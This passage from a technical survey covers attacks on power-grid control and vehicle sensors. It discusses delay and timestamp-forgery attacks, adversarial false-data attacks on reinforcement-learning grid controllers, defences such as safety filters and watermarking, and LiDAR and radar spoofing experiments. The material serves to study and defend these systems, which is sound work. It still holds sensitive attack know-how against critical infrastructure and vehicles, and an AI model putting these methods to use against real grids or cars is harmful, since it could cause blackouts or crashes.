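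A stable grid can still be unsafe. Lou and colleagues call a system stable if its fluctuations remain bounded, and safe if they stay within prescribed limits, here 0.5 Hz either side of the nominal frequency and the capacity of each line. With a load of 800 MW and a delay of 3 seconds, the grid took nearly 16 minutes to cross a limit when the load was constant, but less than 5 minutes after a sudden 40 MW drop. After a 40 MW increase, it crossed a limit in about two and a half minutes, with or without a delay. An attacker who waits for a disturbance may therefore need less time, but some breaches that follow an attack would have happened anyway.

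A late command can also do harm even when the feedback loop is stable. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a microgrid, a small local grid running on its own, whose controller orders a load to disconnect because generation is too low. If the order arrives late, the shortage continues. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) considers hours-long delays in commands to devices controlled through smart meters. Consumption is first higher than the operator intended, and the command then takes effect after conditions have changed. According to this largely theoretical analysis, the deviation in load is larger and lasts longer than if the attacker had blocked the command. To threaten grid frequency across a continent, an attacker would need to shift a lot of power at once.

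### Varying delays and lost data

The delay margin assumes a constant delay, but network delays vary, and the effect on stability depends on how they vary. Bernard and Crauste (2014), in *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay*, studied a loop that always responds to a fixed mixture of older and newer values. They proved that if the loop is stable with a single constant delay, it is also stable with any mixture that has the same average delay.

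This reassuring result does not extend to delays that change over time, and packet loss shows why. Suppose the controller in the simple loop receives a fresh reading every h seconds and reuses it until the next one arrives. The error then changes at a constant rate between readings, so that

next error = (1 − kh) × current error

The swings grow when kh exceeds 2, which for k = 2 per second means gaps of more than 1 second between measurements. During a 1-second gap, the age of the data rises from zero to 1 second and averages half a second. The same loop stays stable under a constant delay of up to 0.785 seconds, so an operator who monitors only the average latency could miss a dangerous pattern.

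Occasional losses do much less damage. If readings normally arrive every 0.4 seconds and k is still 2, each reading reduces the error to 20 per cent of its previous size. Losing one reading makes the error overshoot to −60 per cent, which is still smaller than before. Losing two in a row takes it to −140 per cent, and if the attacker keeps blocking two out of every three readings, the error grows by 40 per cent with each reading that arrives.

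*From Balance to Breach* (2025) simulated a battery that helps control grid frequency. Isolated spikes in latency did not cause oscillations, but delays drawn at random from between 8 and 12 seconds occasionally did. The study suggests that random delays may be harder to detect and counter than a constant delay. *Random delay attack and its applications on load frequency control* (2019) reports that random delays on a sequence of control signals can quickly make a plant's state diverge, even if the controller compensates for delay.

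### What delay does to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine what is likely to happen next. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this model also assumes the world pauses while the controller computes its action. The state of a generator or a moving car keeps changing during that computation.

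A late reading does not reflect what the controller has done since the measurement. Suppose a reading shows a surplus of 10 MW but is five steps old. If the controller has cut generation by 2 MW in each step since then, the surplus is gone, but if it has done nothing, the full 10 MW remains.

The remedy that Alves Neto describes, adding recent history to the input, restores the missing information. For a constant delay of Δ steps, the last observed state and the actions taken since then are enough:

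(last observed state, action 1, action 2, …, action Δ)

With this input, the problem is a Markov decision process again. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) traces this construction to Bertsekas (1987) and Altman and Nain (1992). *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) credits Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003) with showing that the enlarged problem preserves the best achievable performance, so that ordinary learning algorithms can solve it.

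That guarantee concerns the best performance possible with late data. If a power line has failed since the last reading, the controller cannot detect the failure from a list of its past actions, and a controller with fresh data could do better.

The enlarged problem is also much harder to learn. With S possible states, A possible actions and a delay of Δ steps, the number of possible inputs rises from S to S × A^Δ. A problem with 1,000 states and 5 actions has 625,000 possible inputs at a delay of four steps and about 391 million at eight. A neural network does not have to be trained on every input, but it still has to learn how the combinations differ. The effect of each decision also appears later. In the formulation in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021), the next action to take effect is the oldest one pending, whatever the controller chooses now.

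The method requires the controller to know how old its reading is. In the example above, a controller that thought the five-step-old reading was two steps old would count only two of its five cuts. It would calculate a surplus of 6 MW and keep reducing generation, although the true surplus is zero. An attacker can cause this mistake by delaying the data and forging a more recent timestamp. Forging an older timestamp causes the opposite mistake. If a fresh reading of 10 MW appears to be five steps old, the controller subtracts cuts that the reading already reflects and does nothing about a real surplus.

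A controller can manage random delays if they stay within known bounds. The method in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* assumes a maximum delay and observations that arrive in order, and its input includes every action taken since the latest available state. An attacker may violate either assumption. A network built to take five past actions as input cannot accept a sixth, and one trained only on short delays may respond badly to a long one even if the timestamps are correct. Simulations are needed to measure how much performance learned grid controllers lose.

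### Predicting the present state

A controller can use a model to estimate the present state instead of learning how to act on old data. It starts from the last reading, calculates the effect of every command sent since then, and acts on that estimate. If the model and the assumed latency are exact, this removes the delay from the feedback, but the controller still can't detect disturbances that occurred after the last reading.

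With k = 5 per second and no prediction, the simple loop becomes unstable at a latency of 0.314 seconds. A predictor that assumes a latency of 0.5 seconds and has an otherwise perfect model keeps the loop stable until the true latency reaches about 1.25 seconds. Prediction therefore helps a great deal even when the latency estimate is wrong, but an attacker who can add enough delay without changing the apparent latency can still destabilise the loop.

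Victorio and colleagues designed a controller that estimates the delay from the system's behaviour instead of relying on timestamps. It runs a model alongside the plant and uses the mismatch between the two to estimate the delay and correct the commands. Its estimates were within 6 milliseconds of the true delays of 0.15, 0.22 and 0.26 seconds. The controller kept the two-area model working with delays of up to about 0.26 seconds, while the limit without it was 0.19 seconds.

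This is a modest extension, and it depends on favourable conditions. The attack begins once, stays constant and delays every measurement equally. Victorio and colleagues also had to tune the estimator on attacks whose delay they already knew, and they acknowledge that its accuracy depends on when the attack starts. They assume that the measured quantities change at a constant rate during the delay, an approximation that worsens as the delay grows.

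The design also ran on a controller board, where one signal travelled out and back through a physical connection with a delay of 1 second. The controller kept working, but only one of the model's ten measured quantities was late. The power grid was still simulated, so the test is better evidence of whether the software can run in real time than of how it would perform on a real grid.

### Lowering the gain

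Halving the gain in the simple loop doubles its delay margin without requiring the controller to predict anything, but it also slows the response to genuine disturbances. In *Time delay effects in the control of synchronous electricity grids* (2019), the time that frequency control takes to remove a deviation is the inverse of one of its gains, so halving that gain doubles the recovery time.

Lou and colleagues used this trade-off to build an automatic defence. When the measured delay is longer than usual, their system first checks whether the grid is stable. A small neural network then predicts whether the grid will remain safe. If not, the system looks for the highest gain that would restore safety, and disconnects customers only if the lowest permitted gain is not enough. They used a neural network because a full simulation took 138 seconds, too long to be useful during an attack, while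 the network needed about 0.03 milliseconds. Its error rates on 7,000 test cases were generally below 5 per cent.

In one simulation with a 1,000 MW load and a 4-second delay, a sudden 5 per cent change in load would have taken the frequency outside its limits. Lowering the gain from 10 to 5 prevented this. After an 8 per cent change, lowering the gain was not enough, and the system also had to disconnect 10 per cent of the load.

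In another run, the network classified a safe grid as unsafe, and the system disconnected 8 per cent of the load. Lou and colleagues consider such false alarms minor because the frequency settled quickly, but they would probably matter to the customers who lost power. The defence also assumes a constant delay and trustworthy timestamps.

If a system drifts away from its target without control, the gain can only be lowered so far, because the controller needs a minimum gain to hold the system in place. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) shows that, for a system whose error grows at a rate ρ without control, proportional feedback fails at any gain once the delay reaches 1/ρ. For example, if the error grows at 0.5 per second, no gain can stabilize the system with a delay of 2 seconds.

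### Rejecting stale data

A controller can also discard any reading older than a fixed limit. This prevents it from treating old data as current, but leaves it with nothing new to act on. If it reuses the last accepted value, that value also becomes stale. The controller therefore needs a safe fallback. In frequency control, the central system could stop adjusting set-points and leave the generators' own governors to respond to the frequency they measure locally. This usually limits a deviation but does not fully restore the frequency to its nominal value.

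Rejecting late measurements also gives an attacker who can delay data the same power as one who can block it. But it makes the attack visible, since operators notice missing data more easily than slightly late data. The delay limit is hard to choose because a strict one discards useful readings whenever the network is busy, while a loose one may exceed the delay margin.

The timestamp check is reliable only if the clocks are accurate. A cryptographic signature that covers the timestamp prevents someone on the network from changing it, but cannot correct a sensor clock that is wrong. If the clock is set by satellite, a false satellite signal can make the sensor sign an incorrect time.

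## Simulation studies of learned grid controllers under attack

Theory can show which false measurements pass a grid's checks and how much latency a control loop tolerates, but not how a trained controller will respond to false or delayed data, because that depends on what the controller learned. Researchers study this by attacking trained controllers in simulated grids. Most of the detailed results are now historical. They date from 2021 to 2024 and describe the controllers of those years and the attacks that people then knew how to compute.

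### The Learning to Run a Power Network competition

Many of these experiments use software from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions in which entrants' programs operate a simulated transmission grid. The competitions use Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. Each scenario sets demand and generation at five-minute intervals. The program has to prevent a blackout for as long as possible while maintenance and accidents take lines out of service.

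The program can change generator output or the grid's topology. Each substation has two busbars, the conductors that join lines together, and moving a line from one to the other redirects power away from an overloaded path. A competition grid with 36 substations and 59 lines has about 1.9 × 10²¹ possible topologies, far too many to check one by one, which is why many entrants used reinforcement learning.

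### Attacks that disconnect lines

*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on the winning controllers from two L2RPN competitions held in 2020. The adversary was trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward rose when the controller's fell. It could disconnect a line once every 50 steps, or about every four hours, and could choose from roughly a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues removed from its list any line whose loss caused an immediate blackout.

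The adversary did not falsify any data, so the controllers received accurate information about a damaged grid. The table gives the average number of five-minute steps before a blackout, out of a maximum of 864 (three days).

| Controller and grid | No attack | Random lines cut | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaist-agent, 14 buses | 813 | 343 | 160 |
| Kaist-agent, part of a 118-bus grid | 738 | 55 | 35 |
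| PARL-agent, another version of the 118-bus grid | 864 | 104 | 7 |

On the larger grid, the Kaist-agent's survival fell from about 61 hours to less than three against the learned adversary. Random cuts alone reduced it to 55 steps, so most of the loss did not require a learned adversary. The PARL-agent handled random cuts better but lasted only 35 minutes against the learned adversary. Operators normally plan a grid to survive the loss of any one component, yet in most runs the learned adversary caused a blackout with a single cut. Pan and colleagues compared only learned controllers, so it is unclear how much better a conventional controller would have done on the same scenarios.

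An adversary trained against one controller also worked against others. One trained against the Kaist-agent cut the survival time of a third-placed competitor from 451 steps to 98, while one trained against that competitor cut it only to 186. This suggests that the first adversary had learned which lines were critical to the grid, and that keeping a controller's code secret would give limited protection. The first adversary also reversed the ranking of the two controllers, since the Kaist-agent lasted much longer than the competitor without an attack but only 18 steps against this adversary.

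Pan and colleagues then used adversarial training, training the Kaist-agent for 100 epochs (rounds of training) in the usual way and for another 100 while the adversary cut lines. In a separate set of runs, survival against the learned adversary rose from 46 steps to 333, and survival against random cuts rose from 65 to 308. Retraining also improved normal operation, with no blackouts in the ten test scenarios. It required twice as much training, plus the work of training the adversary. A controller trained against random cuts instead lasted only 24 steps against the learned adversary.

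The retrained controller's 333 steps cover only about 28 of a possible 72 hours. The adversary also stopped learning before the retraining began, so it never searched for weaknesses in the new controller. When Haider and colleagues let an attacker adapt to their measurement-shuffling defence, they found much larger errors in the recovered data.

Opponents have since become common in the benchmark. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists Grid2Op test environments with 5 to 118 substations, some of which include an opponent. *RL2Grid* (2025), a newer benchmark designed with major transmission operators, also uses Grid2Op and standardises the tasks and rewards to make results easier to compare.

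*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) trained controllers with and without an opponent, five times each. With an opponent, the controllers' rewards during training were lower but varied less, which the paper presents as a sign of more robust behaviour. The lower variation is weak evidence on its own, since it could also arise because the opponent ends most runs early.

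### Small false measurements

Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, falsified the controllers' measurements without altering the grid itself. The three controllers regulated voltage by setting the output of generators and batteries. Two were neural networks trained with the standard reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and A2C. The third was a model predictive controller (MPC), a conventional design that uses an explicit, simplified model of the grid to choose the best action at each step.

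The attacker could not see inside a controller, but could submit trial inputs and observe the resulting actions. It used these results to find a change to the readings, of at most 5 per cent, that shifted the action as far as possible. The table shows the average reward, which falls with energy losses, overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits. Values closer to zero are better.

| Grid | Controller | True readings | Random errors | Chosen errors |
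|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 buses | MPC | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 6 buses | PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 6 buses | A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 39 buses | MPC | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| 39 buses | PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| 39 buses | A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

The fairest comparison is between MPC and A2C on the 39-bus grid, because they performed equally well with true readings. Deliberately chosen errors reduced MPC's performance by about 1.0 and A2C's by about 6.8. But results varied widely between tests, and the PPO controller on the larger grid did better with random errors than with none, so small differences in the table mean little.

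In another test on the 6-bus grid, false readings caused the PPO controller to charge a battery during peak demand. This overloaded a line for more than 8 hours out of 24.

Chen and colleagues also attacked a controller they had trained for L2RPN. Its reward fell by 79 per cent, and its survival fell from about 18 steps (an hour and a half) to 5. Because the controller survived so briefly even without an attack, this result is a poor guide to how a competent one would behave.

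### False measurements during an emergency

After a fault, the voltage may stay so low that the only remedy is to disconnect some customers, which engineers call load shedding. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control*, Wan, Zeng and Sun (2022) studied a learned controller for this task on a 39-bus grid. It received the voltages at four buses and the remaining load at three, and decided how much load to disconnect at those three. The voltage had to recover to 95 per cent of its nominal value within four seconds.

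The attacker knew the controller's neural network and used small false readings to push it towards not disconnecting any load. Wan and colleagues found that the voltage was below the required recovery curve 0.7 per cent of the time without an attack and 0.9 per cent under general-purpose attacks from the machine-learning literature. Attacks aimed at preventing load shedding raised this to between 27 and 39 per cent, although they changed the readings by the same total amount. Testing this controller with only general-purpose attacks could therefore make it look safe.

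The attacks also worked without access to the target controller. False readings computed against one controller reduced the rewards of two others, trained with different algorithms, to about 8 and 4 times below normal.

Wan and colleagues proposed a defence that needs no retraining. They assumed that an attacker would mainly alter the newest reading, so the defence replaces it with whichever recent reading differs from it most. This reduced the time below the recovery curve to between 0.7 and 16 per cent, depending on the attack. With a variant that swaps the two readings, the figure was between 3 and 18 per cent. Without an attack, either version lowered the reward by about 5 per cent.

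In effect, the defence protects the controller by giving it older data. This does little harm when readings arrive quickly and change slowly, but in a sudden voltage collapse the newest reading may differ from the others because the voltage really has dropped. Wan and colleagues argue that an attacker who knew about the defence would have to spread the changes more evenly, which would weaken the attack, but they did not test this.

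### False measurements that obey the power-flow equations

Chen and colleagues limited the size of the false data but did not require the readings to agree with one another. Whether a residual test would catch such an attack depends on the meters' accuracy. In the three-bus example above, a 5 per cent change to a flow of 0.20 is 0.01, which is no larger than a meter's ordinary error.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested a false-data attack on learned grid controllers in *Physics-Constrained Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based SCOPF*. Security-constrained optimal power flow (SCOPF) is the task of finding the cheapest generator settings that keep a grid within its limits even if a component fails. The attack uses a function that constructs false data satisfying the grid's nonlinear equations, so it can search freely for the data that most mislead the controller.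 In tests on winning controllers from three L2RPN competitions held in 2019 and 2020, the attack strongly affected decisions and evaded bad-data detection.

Like hidden attacks of the form a = Hc, these false readings pass the grid's residual test, so passing the test is no evidence that readings are safe to give to a learned controller.

### Why some controllers suffer more

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) studied a much smaller system, a battery in one building. The controller used 31 inputs, such as temperature, sunlight, electricity prices and demand, to decide when to charge and discharge the battery. Without an attack, it reduced the building's electricity consumption to 88% of what it would have been with no controller.

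One attack changed about 99 per cent of the controller's decisions but raised consumption only to 0.91. Most of the changes were small, such as charging slightly faster. A second attack pushed the controller towards the worst possible action at every step and raised consumption to 3.27. To do this, it had to change temperature readings by several degrees each time, which an operator looking at the data would have noticed.

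Broda-Milian and colleagues then designed an attack that only had to switch the decision from charging to discharging or vice versa. They tested it on controllers that choose from 20 fixed charging levels and on others that can choose any value within a range. A version small enough to pass a standard statistical test had the following effects.

| Controller | Type of action | Increase in consumption |
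|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20 fixed levels | 0.025 |
| PPO | Any value in a range | 0.104 |
| SAC | Any value in a range | 0.085 |

The controllers in the first two rows were both trained with PPO, so the difference between them comes mainly from the type of action. A controller with fixed levels changes its decision only when another level scores higher than the current one, which may explain why it is harder to disrupt. It also performed almost as well as the SAC controller without an attack. Fixed levels therefore add protection with little loss of performance, but this has only been shown for one battery. A generator that could change its output only in large steps might cause other problems.

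Adversarial training was less successful here than in the experiment by Pan and colleagues. It reduced the damage from every attack, but the retrained controller used more electricity than the ordinary one in normal operation, and more in total under the weaker attacks. Broda-Milian and colleagues do not generally recommend the method for this task, although they think it might suit a large energy store whose failure could affect the grid.

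The two kinds of training probably teach different things. A controller that practises with disconnected lines learns to handle a problem that also occurs without an attacker. Here the adversary could falsify some inputs by up to half their normal range. A controller trained against this may learn to distrust its inputs, and it then loses useful information.

### Learned attackers against conventional frequency control

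Reinforcement learning can also find attacks on controllers that contain no trained model. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Undetectable Attacks against Automatic Generation Control*, Shereen, Kazari and Dán trained an attacker against conventional frequency control in a simulated three-area grid. The attacker had access to the grid's equations and could falsify the measurements sent to the control centre. Its reward increased with the damage it caused and decreased as it came closer to triggering an alarm.

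The attack was tested against two detectors. One raises an alarm when the area control error becomes too large. The other uses a model of the grid to estimate its state without knowing how demand has changed, then checks the measurements against that estimate. The attack pushed the frequency beyond critical limits without triggering either detector. Detectors trained on data did significantly better, so in this case machine learning improved both the attack and the defence.

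Prasad, Hassanaly and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of False Data Injection Schemes on Frequency Controllers with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an attacker against inverters, the devices that connect batteries and solar panels to the grid. Each inverter on their 10-bus grid adjusted its power in proportion to the frequency deviation. The attacker could change the constant of proportionality at one inverter at a time. With a negative constant, the inverter pushes the frequency further from its nominal value instead of bringing it back. Although the researchers call this false data injection, the attack changes the controller's settings, not its measurements.

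Prasad and colleagues first tried all 30 attacks that tamper with one inverter in the same way throughout. The best scored 584 on their measure of disturbance. They then trained the attacker three times, and the resulting strategies scored 584, 590 and 1,085. The highest score is misleading because the attacker had partly learned to exploit the simulation software. The simulated frequency made sudden jumps, which Prasad and colleagues attribute to numerical errors.

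### Whether learned controllers are more fragile

These studies do not allow a simple ranking of learned and conventional controllers, because researchers tested them differently. In most attacks on learned controllers, the false data must stay close to the true readings, and the attacker knows the neural network or can query it. In Shereen and colleagues' attack on frequency control, the attacker knows the physics of the grid and must stay below the thresholds of particular detectors. A conventional controller can fail under this second kind of attack and still do well under the first.

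The comparison by Chen and colleagues is the most direct evidence that learned controllers are more sensitive to small errors than conventional ones. A plausible reason is that their conventional controller calculates each action from a model of the grid, while ordinary reinforcement learning only penalises a controller for breaking the grid's limits during training. Nothing in the trained network enforces those limits afterwards.

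But the comparison covers only two small grids, two training algorithms, one conventional design and errors of up to 5 per cent. Larger false readings that satisfy the grid's equations can mislead any controller that relies on them, as in the attacks on frequency control. The evidence therefore supports the limited conclusion that learned controllers can react badly to small errors that a model-based controller tolerates, but that replacing them with conventional ones would not remove the danger from false data. A better test would give both kinds of controller the same grid and detectors, and train a separate attacker against each.

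### Defences from 2025 and 2026

*Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended adversarial training with robust constrained reinforcement learning. The controller trains against the worst attack the method can find ("robust") and must also respect physical limits such as line capacity ("constrained").

The method has three stages. The first computes the cheapest way to run the grid. The second finds the most damaging way to force generators to reduce their output, within a fixed limit on the attack's total size. With a limit of 2, for example, the attacker could shut down two generators completely or halve the output of four. In the third stage, a program learns to control batteries to restore normal conditions. On standard test grids, the trained program computed its response to coordinated attacks in 0.21 milliseconds.

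That figure covers only the time needed to calculate an action, while restoring the grid also depends on communication and equipment. The training setup also favours the defence, because every generator the attacker can reach has a battery at the same location. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues also assume that the controller can observe the attack. Their results therefore apply to generators that have actually lost power, and provide no direct evidence about false reports of lost power.

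*Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) dealt with falsified data more directly. A virtual power plant is a company or program that coordinates many small generators and batteries. It usually has no map of the local network, so it cannot run the checks that a grid operator can.

Their defence makes small, secret changes to the output of some devices and looks for the effect on the voltage at others:

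change in voltage ≈ xₚ × change in active power + x_q × change in reactive power + noise

The program estimates the constants xₚ and x_q from earlier responses, so it does not need a map. If xₚ is 0.1 volts per kilowatt and a battery secretly raises its active power by 10 kilowatts, the voltage at the other device should rise by about 1 volt. A fabricated reading will not contain that rise and a delayed one will show it late, so the method can help reveal both. It is a form of dynamic watermarking and has the same weakness against errors added to live readings.

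Reinforcement learning determines when to make the changes, how large to make them and which devices to use. It is guided by a game-theoretic model in which the attacker responds to the defence. The program starts with uncertain estimates of the type of attack and how aggressive or stealthy the attacker is, then updates them as evidence arrives. Algikar and colleagues report effective detection on simulated local networks with 13 and 123 buses, including after changes to the network's layout. The learned part improves detection, but the grid still needs another way to operate safely after detecting an attack.

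The hybrid controller by Siddique and Zafar is one of the few designs whose model includes both late and false data. Its simulated network has varying latency and can lose packets, and the tests on the 33-node grid also include false data injection. Programs near the equipment can keep running without the cloud, which limits how much a slow connection affects them. Siddique and Zafar report that the controller outperformed their baselines on cost, response time, stability and a resilience index. They developed that index themselves, so its scores cannot be compared with the results of the earlier attacks.

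Testing false readings and latency together matters because a defence against one can make the other worse. The defence by Wan and colleagues handles false readings by using older ones, which adds latency. And if the last reading is wrong by 5 megawatts, a predictor that compensates for latency starts with the same error.

### Safety filters

A safety filter is a separate program between a controller and the equipment. It checks each proposed action against the limits of the grid. If the action is safe, the filter lets it through, and if not, it substitutes the closest action that is:

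u_safe = the action closest to u, among those that keep the estimated state x̂ within its limits

Here u is the action the learned controller proposes. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues use a similar idea during training, mapping proposed actions onto feasible ones. A filter is appealing because engineers only have to write down the limits and a reliable model of how actions affect the grid, without having to understand the neural network.

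If the filter uses the same state estimate x̂ as the controller, a false reading can mislead both. For example, suppose that in the three-bus grid, the line from bus 1 to bus 3 is already at its capacity of 0.30 and the other two lines carry 0.15 each. An attacker lowers the readings for P13 and P23 by 0.10 each, to 0.20 and 0.05. The check P12 + P23 = P13 still holds, because 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20.

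The learned controller now proposes to move 0.15 units of generation from bus 3 to bus 1, where it is cheaper. Two thirds of the extra power, 0.10, will take the direct line. The filter adds this to the false reading of 0.20, gets 0.30 and approves the action. The true flow rises to 0.40, a third more than the line can carry. With correct readings, the filter would have rejected any increase in the line's flow.

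| Line from bus 1 to bus 3 | Before the action | After the action | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow calculated by the filter | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| True flow | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

A safety margin helps only if it is larger than the false change. A margin of 0.10 would have stopped this action, but it would also leave a third of the line's capacity unused every day. An attacker who can construct a hidden change may choose its size, so no fixed margin covers every case. Old data can also lead the filter to approve an action that was safe when the sensors took their readings but no longer is.

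A filter protects better if it has its own source of information, such as a separate current sensor on the line with its own connection, because an attacker then has to falsify both sources consistently. A simpler option is to limit how far the controller can move any generator in one step. This limit works even when every measurement is false, but it also slows the response to real emergencies.

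### What the simulations leave out

Protection relays are the most important equipment missing from these simulations. A relay measures the current or voltage locally and disconnects a line or generator when the value is dangerous. It works without the control centre's estimate, so it can stop some of the damage that the simulations predict. The model used by Prasad and colleagues includes the grid's inertia and the response of inverters, but nothing that disconnects equipment when the frequency moves too far from its normal value.

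Relays can also make an outage spread. In the safety-filter example, a relay might disconnect the overloaded line. All 0.60 units going from bus 1 to bus 3 would then have to pass through bus 2, tripling the flow on each of the other two lines. A simulation without relays can therefore overstate or understate the harm an attack would do.

The simulations also leave out human operators, whose value depends on the speed of the attack. The Kaist-agent survived for almost three hours against the learned adversary. In that time, operators could have noticed the disconnected line, taken over from the controller and called for more generation. They could not have intervened in the emergency that Wan and colleagues studied, where the voltage had four seconds to recover.

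Most of the studies also leave out the hardest part of a real attack, which is gaining access. Prasad and colleagues assume that the attacker has already broken into the inverters and can observe the whole grid. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the measurements, alter them and query the controller. Broda-Milian and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who trains a copy of the controller from records of its past inputs and actions. The attack still worked but needed larger changes to the data. To cancel the benefit of the controller with 20 fixed levels, the attacker had to change inputs by about 13 per cent of their range, well above the 3 per cent at which the statistical test began to detect attacks.

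A simulated attacker can also practise without consequences. Prasad and colleagues trained theirs for 7.2 million steps, equivalent to 14,400 attempts at a five-second attack, all starting from the same disturbance. Nobody could make that many attempts on a working grid without being noticed, so a real attacker would need an accurate simulator of the target, and any difference between the simulator and the grid could weaken the attack. However, an attacker who gets into a grid can change tactics when a defence responds, and most of the defences here have been tested only against attacks that their designers prepared in advance.

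## Physical experiments on LiDAR, radar and cameras

The simulated attackers in the previous section wrote false numbers directly into a controller's input. To spoof a vehicle's sensor, an attacker has to send light or radio waves that the sensor registers as genuine, keep them aimed at the sensor as the vehicle moves, and produce false data that the vehicle's software treats as real. LiDAR experiments have tackled these steps one at a time, progressing from attacks at a distance of one metre in 2015 to attacks on a car travelling at 60 km/h in 2025.

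### What each sensor assumes

A LiDAR times each reflected laser pulse and calculates

distance = speed of light × waiting time / 2

A LiDAR sensor calculates distance by timing a light pulse's round trip, multiplying by the speed of light and dividing by two. Guesmi and Shafique (2024) explain in *Navigating Threats* that the sensor repeats this measurement in many directions to build a cloud of points, in which a trained model then looks for cars and pedestrians. The sensor treats the pulse it receives as an echo of the one it sent, so if an attacker's pulse arrives at the right moment, the sensor records a point where there is nothing. Each nanosecond's change in the timing of the attacker's pulse moves that point by 15 centimetres.

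A common type of car radar sends a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily and compares it with the wave that returns. If the frequency rises by 10 megahertz every microsecond, an echo from 30 metres away, which takes 0.2 microseconds to arrive, is 2 megahertz lower than the outgoing wave at that moment. The radar converts this difference into a distance. It processes any wave with the right pattern as a reflection, so an imitation that differs from the outgoing wave by 1 megahertz appears as an object 15 metres away.

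A camera records whatever light enters its lens as part of the scene, including a picture projected onto the road and, if the camera does not filter it out, infrared light that people cannot see. It sends out no signal of its own to compare with the light it receives.

An attacker can use a counterfeit signal to make a car brake for an object that isn't there or drive into one it fails to detect. Hiding an object usually requires a longer attack than faking one, because the car may brake if it detects the real object even once. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also list an attack in which false LiDAR signals slow down the detection software, so spoofing can cause latency as well as false readings.

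### Early LiDAR experiments on one sensor

In 2015, Petit and colleagues relayed a LiDAR's own pulses back to it. The false object had to appear in the same direction as the attacker's device, and it could never appear closer than the device, because a relayed pulse always arrives later than an echo from the device itself. In 2017, Shin and colleagues removed the distance restriction by predicting when the sensor would fire next and sending a pulse in time for that measurement. Their target was a Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating sensor with 16 vertical channels, which became the standard target.

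Attackers also had to fool the vehicle's software. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes tests with Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Adding false points to the data was not enough to make Apollo detect an obstacle, so the researchers computed patterns that exploited weaknesses in its trained detector. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) gives the claimed success rate as 75 per cent. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes an attack that required no knowledge of the detector's internal workings.

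Other experiments hid objects from LiDAR. Shin and colleagues overwhelmed the sensor with a continuous beam, which hid a small metal plate for a few seconds. In 2023, Cao and colleagues made an object's points appear so close to the LiDAR that the sensor discarded them. Most LiDARs discard readings at very short distances because they cannot measure those distances accurately.

| Experiment | Greatest distance | Speed of the target | Result |
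|---|---|---|---|
| Petit and colleagues, 2015 | 1 m | Stationary | At least 200 false points |
| Shin and colleagues, 2017 | 5 m | Stationary | About 10 false points; a plate hidden for under 4 seconds |
| *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* | 5 m | Stationary | Up to 200 false points |
| Cao and colleagues, 2023 | 10 m | At most 5 km/h | About 4,000 points removed |

A real car just ahead produces about 2,000 LiDAR points, far more than anyone had by then managed to inject, so faking a car depended on the detector making a mistake. Nobody knew whether results from the VLP-16 LiDAR also applied to other sensors.

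### Tests on newer sensors

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues addressed both doubts in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023) by testing nine LiDARs, three older and six newer. Their improved device injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16 at distances of 2 to 10 metres, across more than 80 degrees of its view. They could draw the shape of a car or a person directly. The points were typically off by about 10 centimetres within one frame and shifted by about 35 centimetres between frames. An attacker with this much control no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the trained detector, because the false points look like a real car.

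The experiment also contradicted an earlier finding that daylight and distance greatly weaken the attack. Cao and colleagues had injected fewer than 1,000 points outdoors at 10 metres, but the improved device injected 6,514. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues suspect that the earlier device had poorly adjusted optics.

The results on the other sensors favoured the defence. Many newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses at random, and some mark their pulses with a "fingerprint", which appears to be the interval between two pulses fired in quick succession. The sensor accepts echoes only if the interval between them matches.

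| Sensor | Relevant feature | False points injected | Attacker can choose the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 (older) | None | 6,523 | Yes |
| Velodyne VLP-32c (older) | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | No |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | No |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | No |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | No |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprint | 113 | No |
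| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | No |

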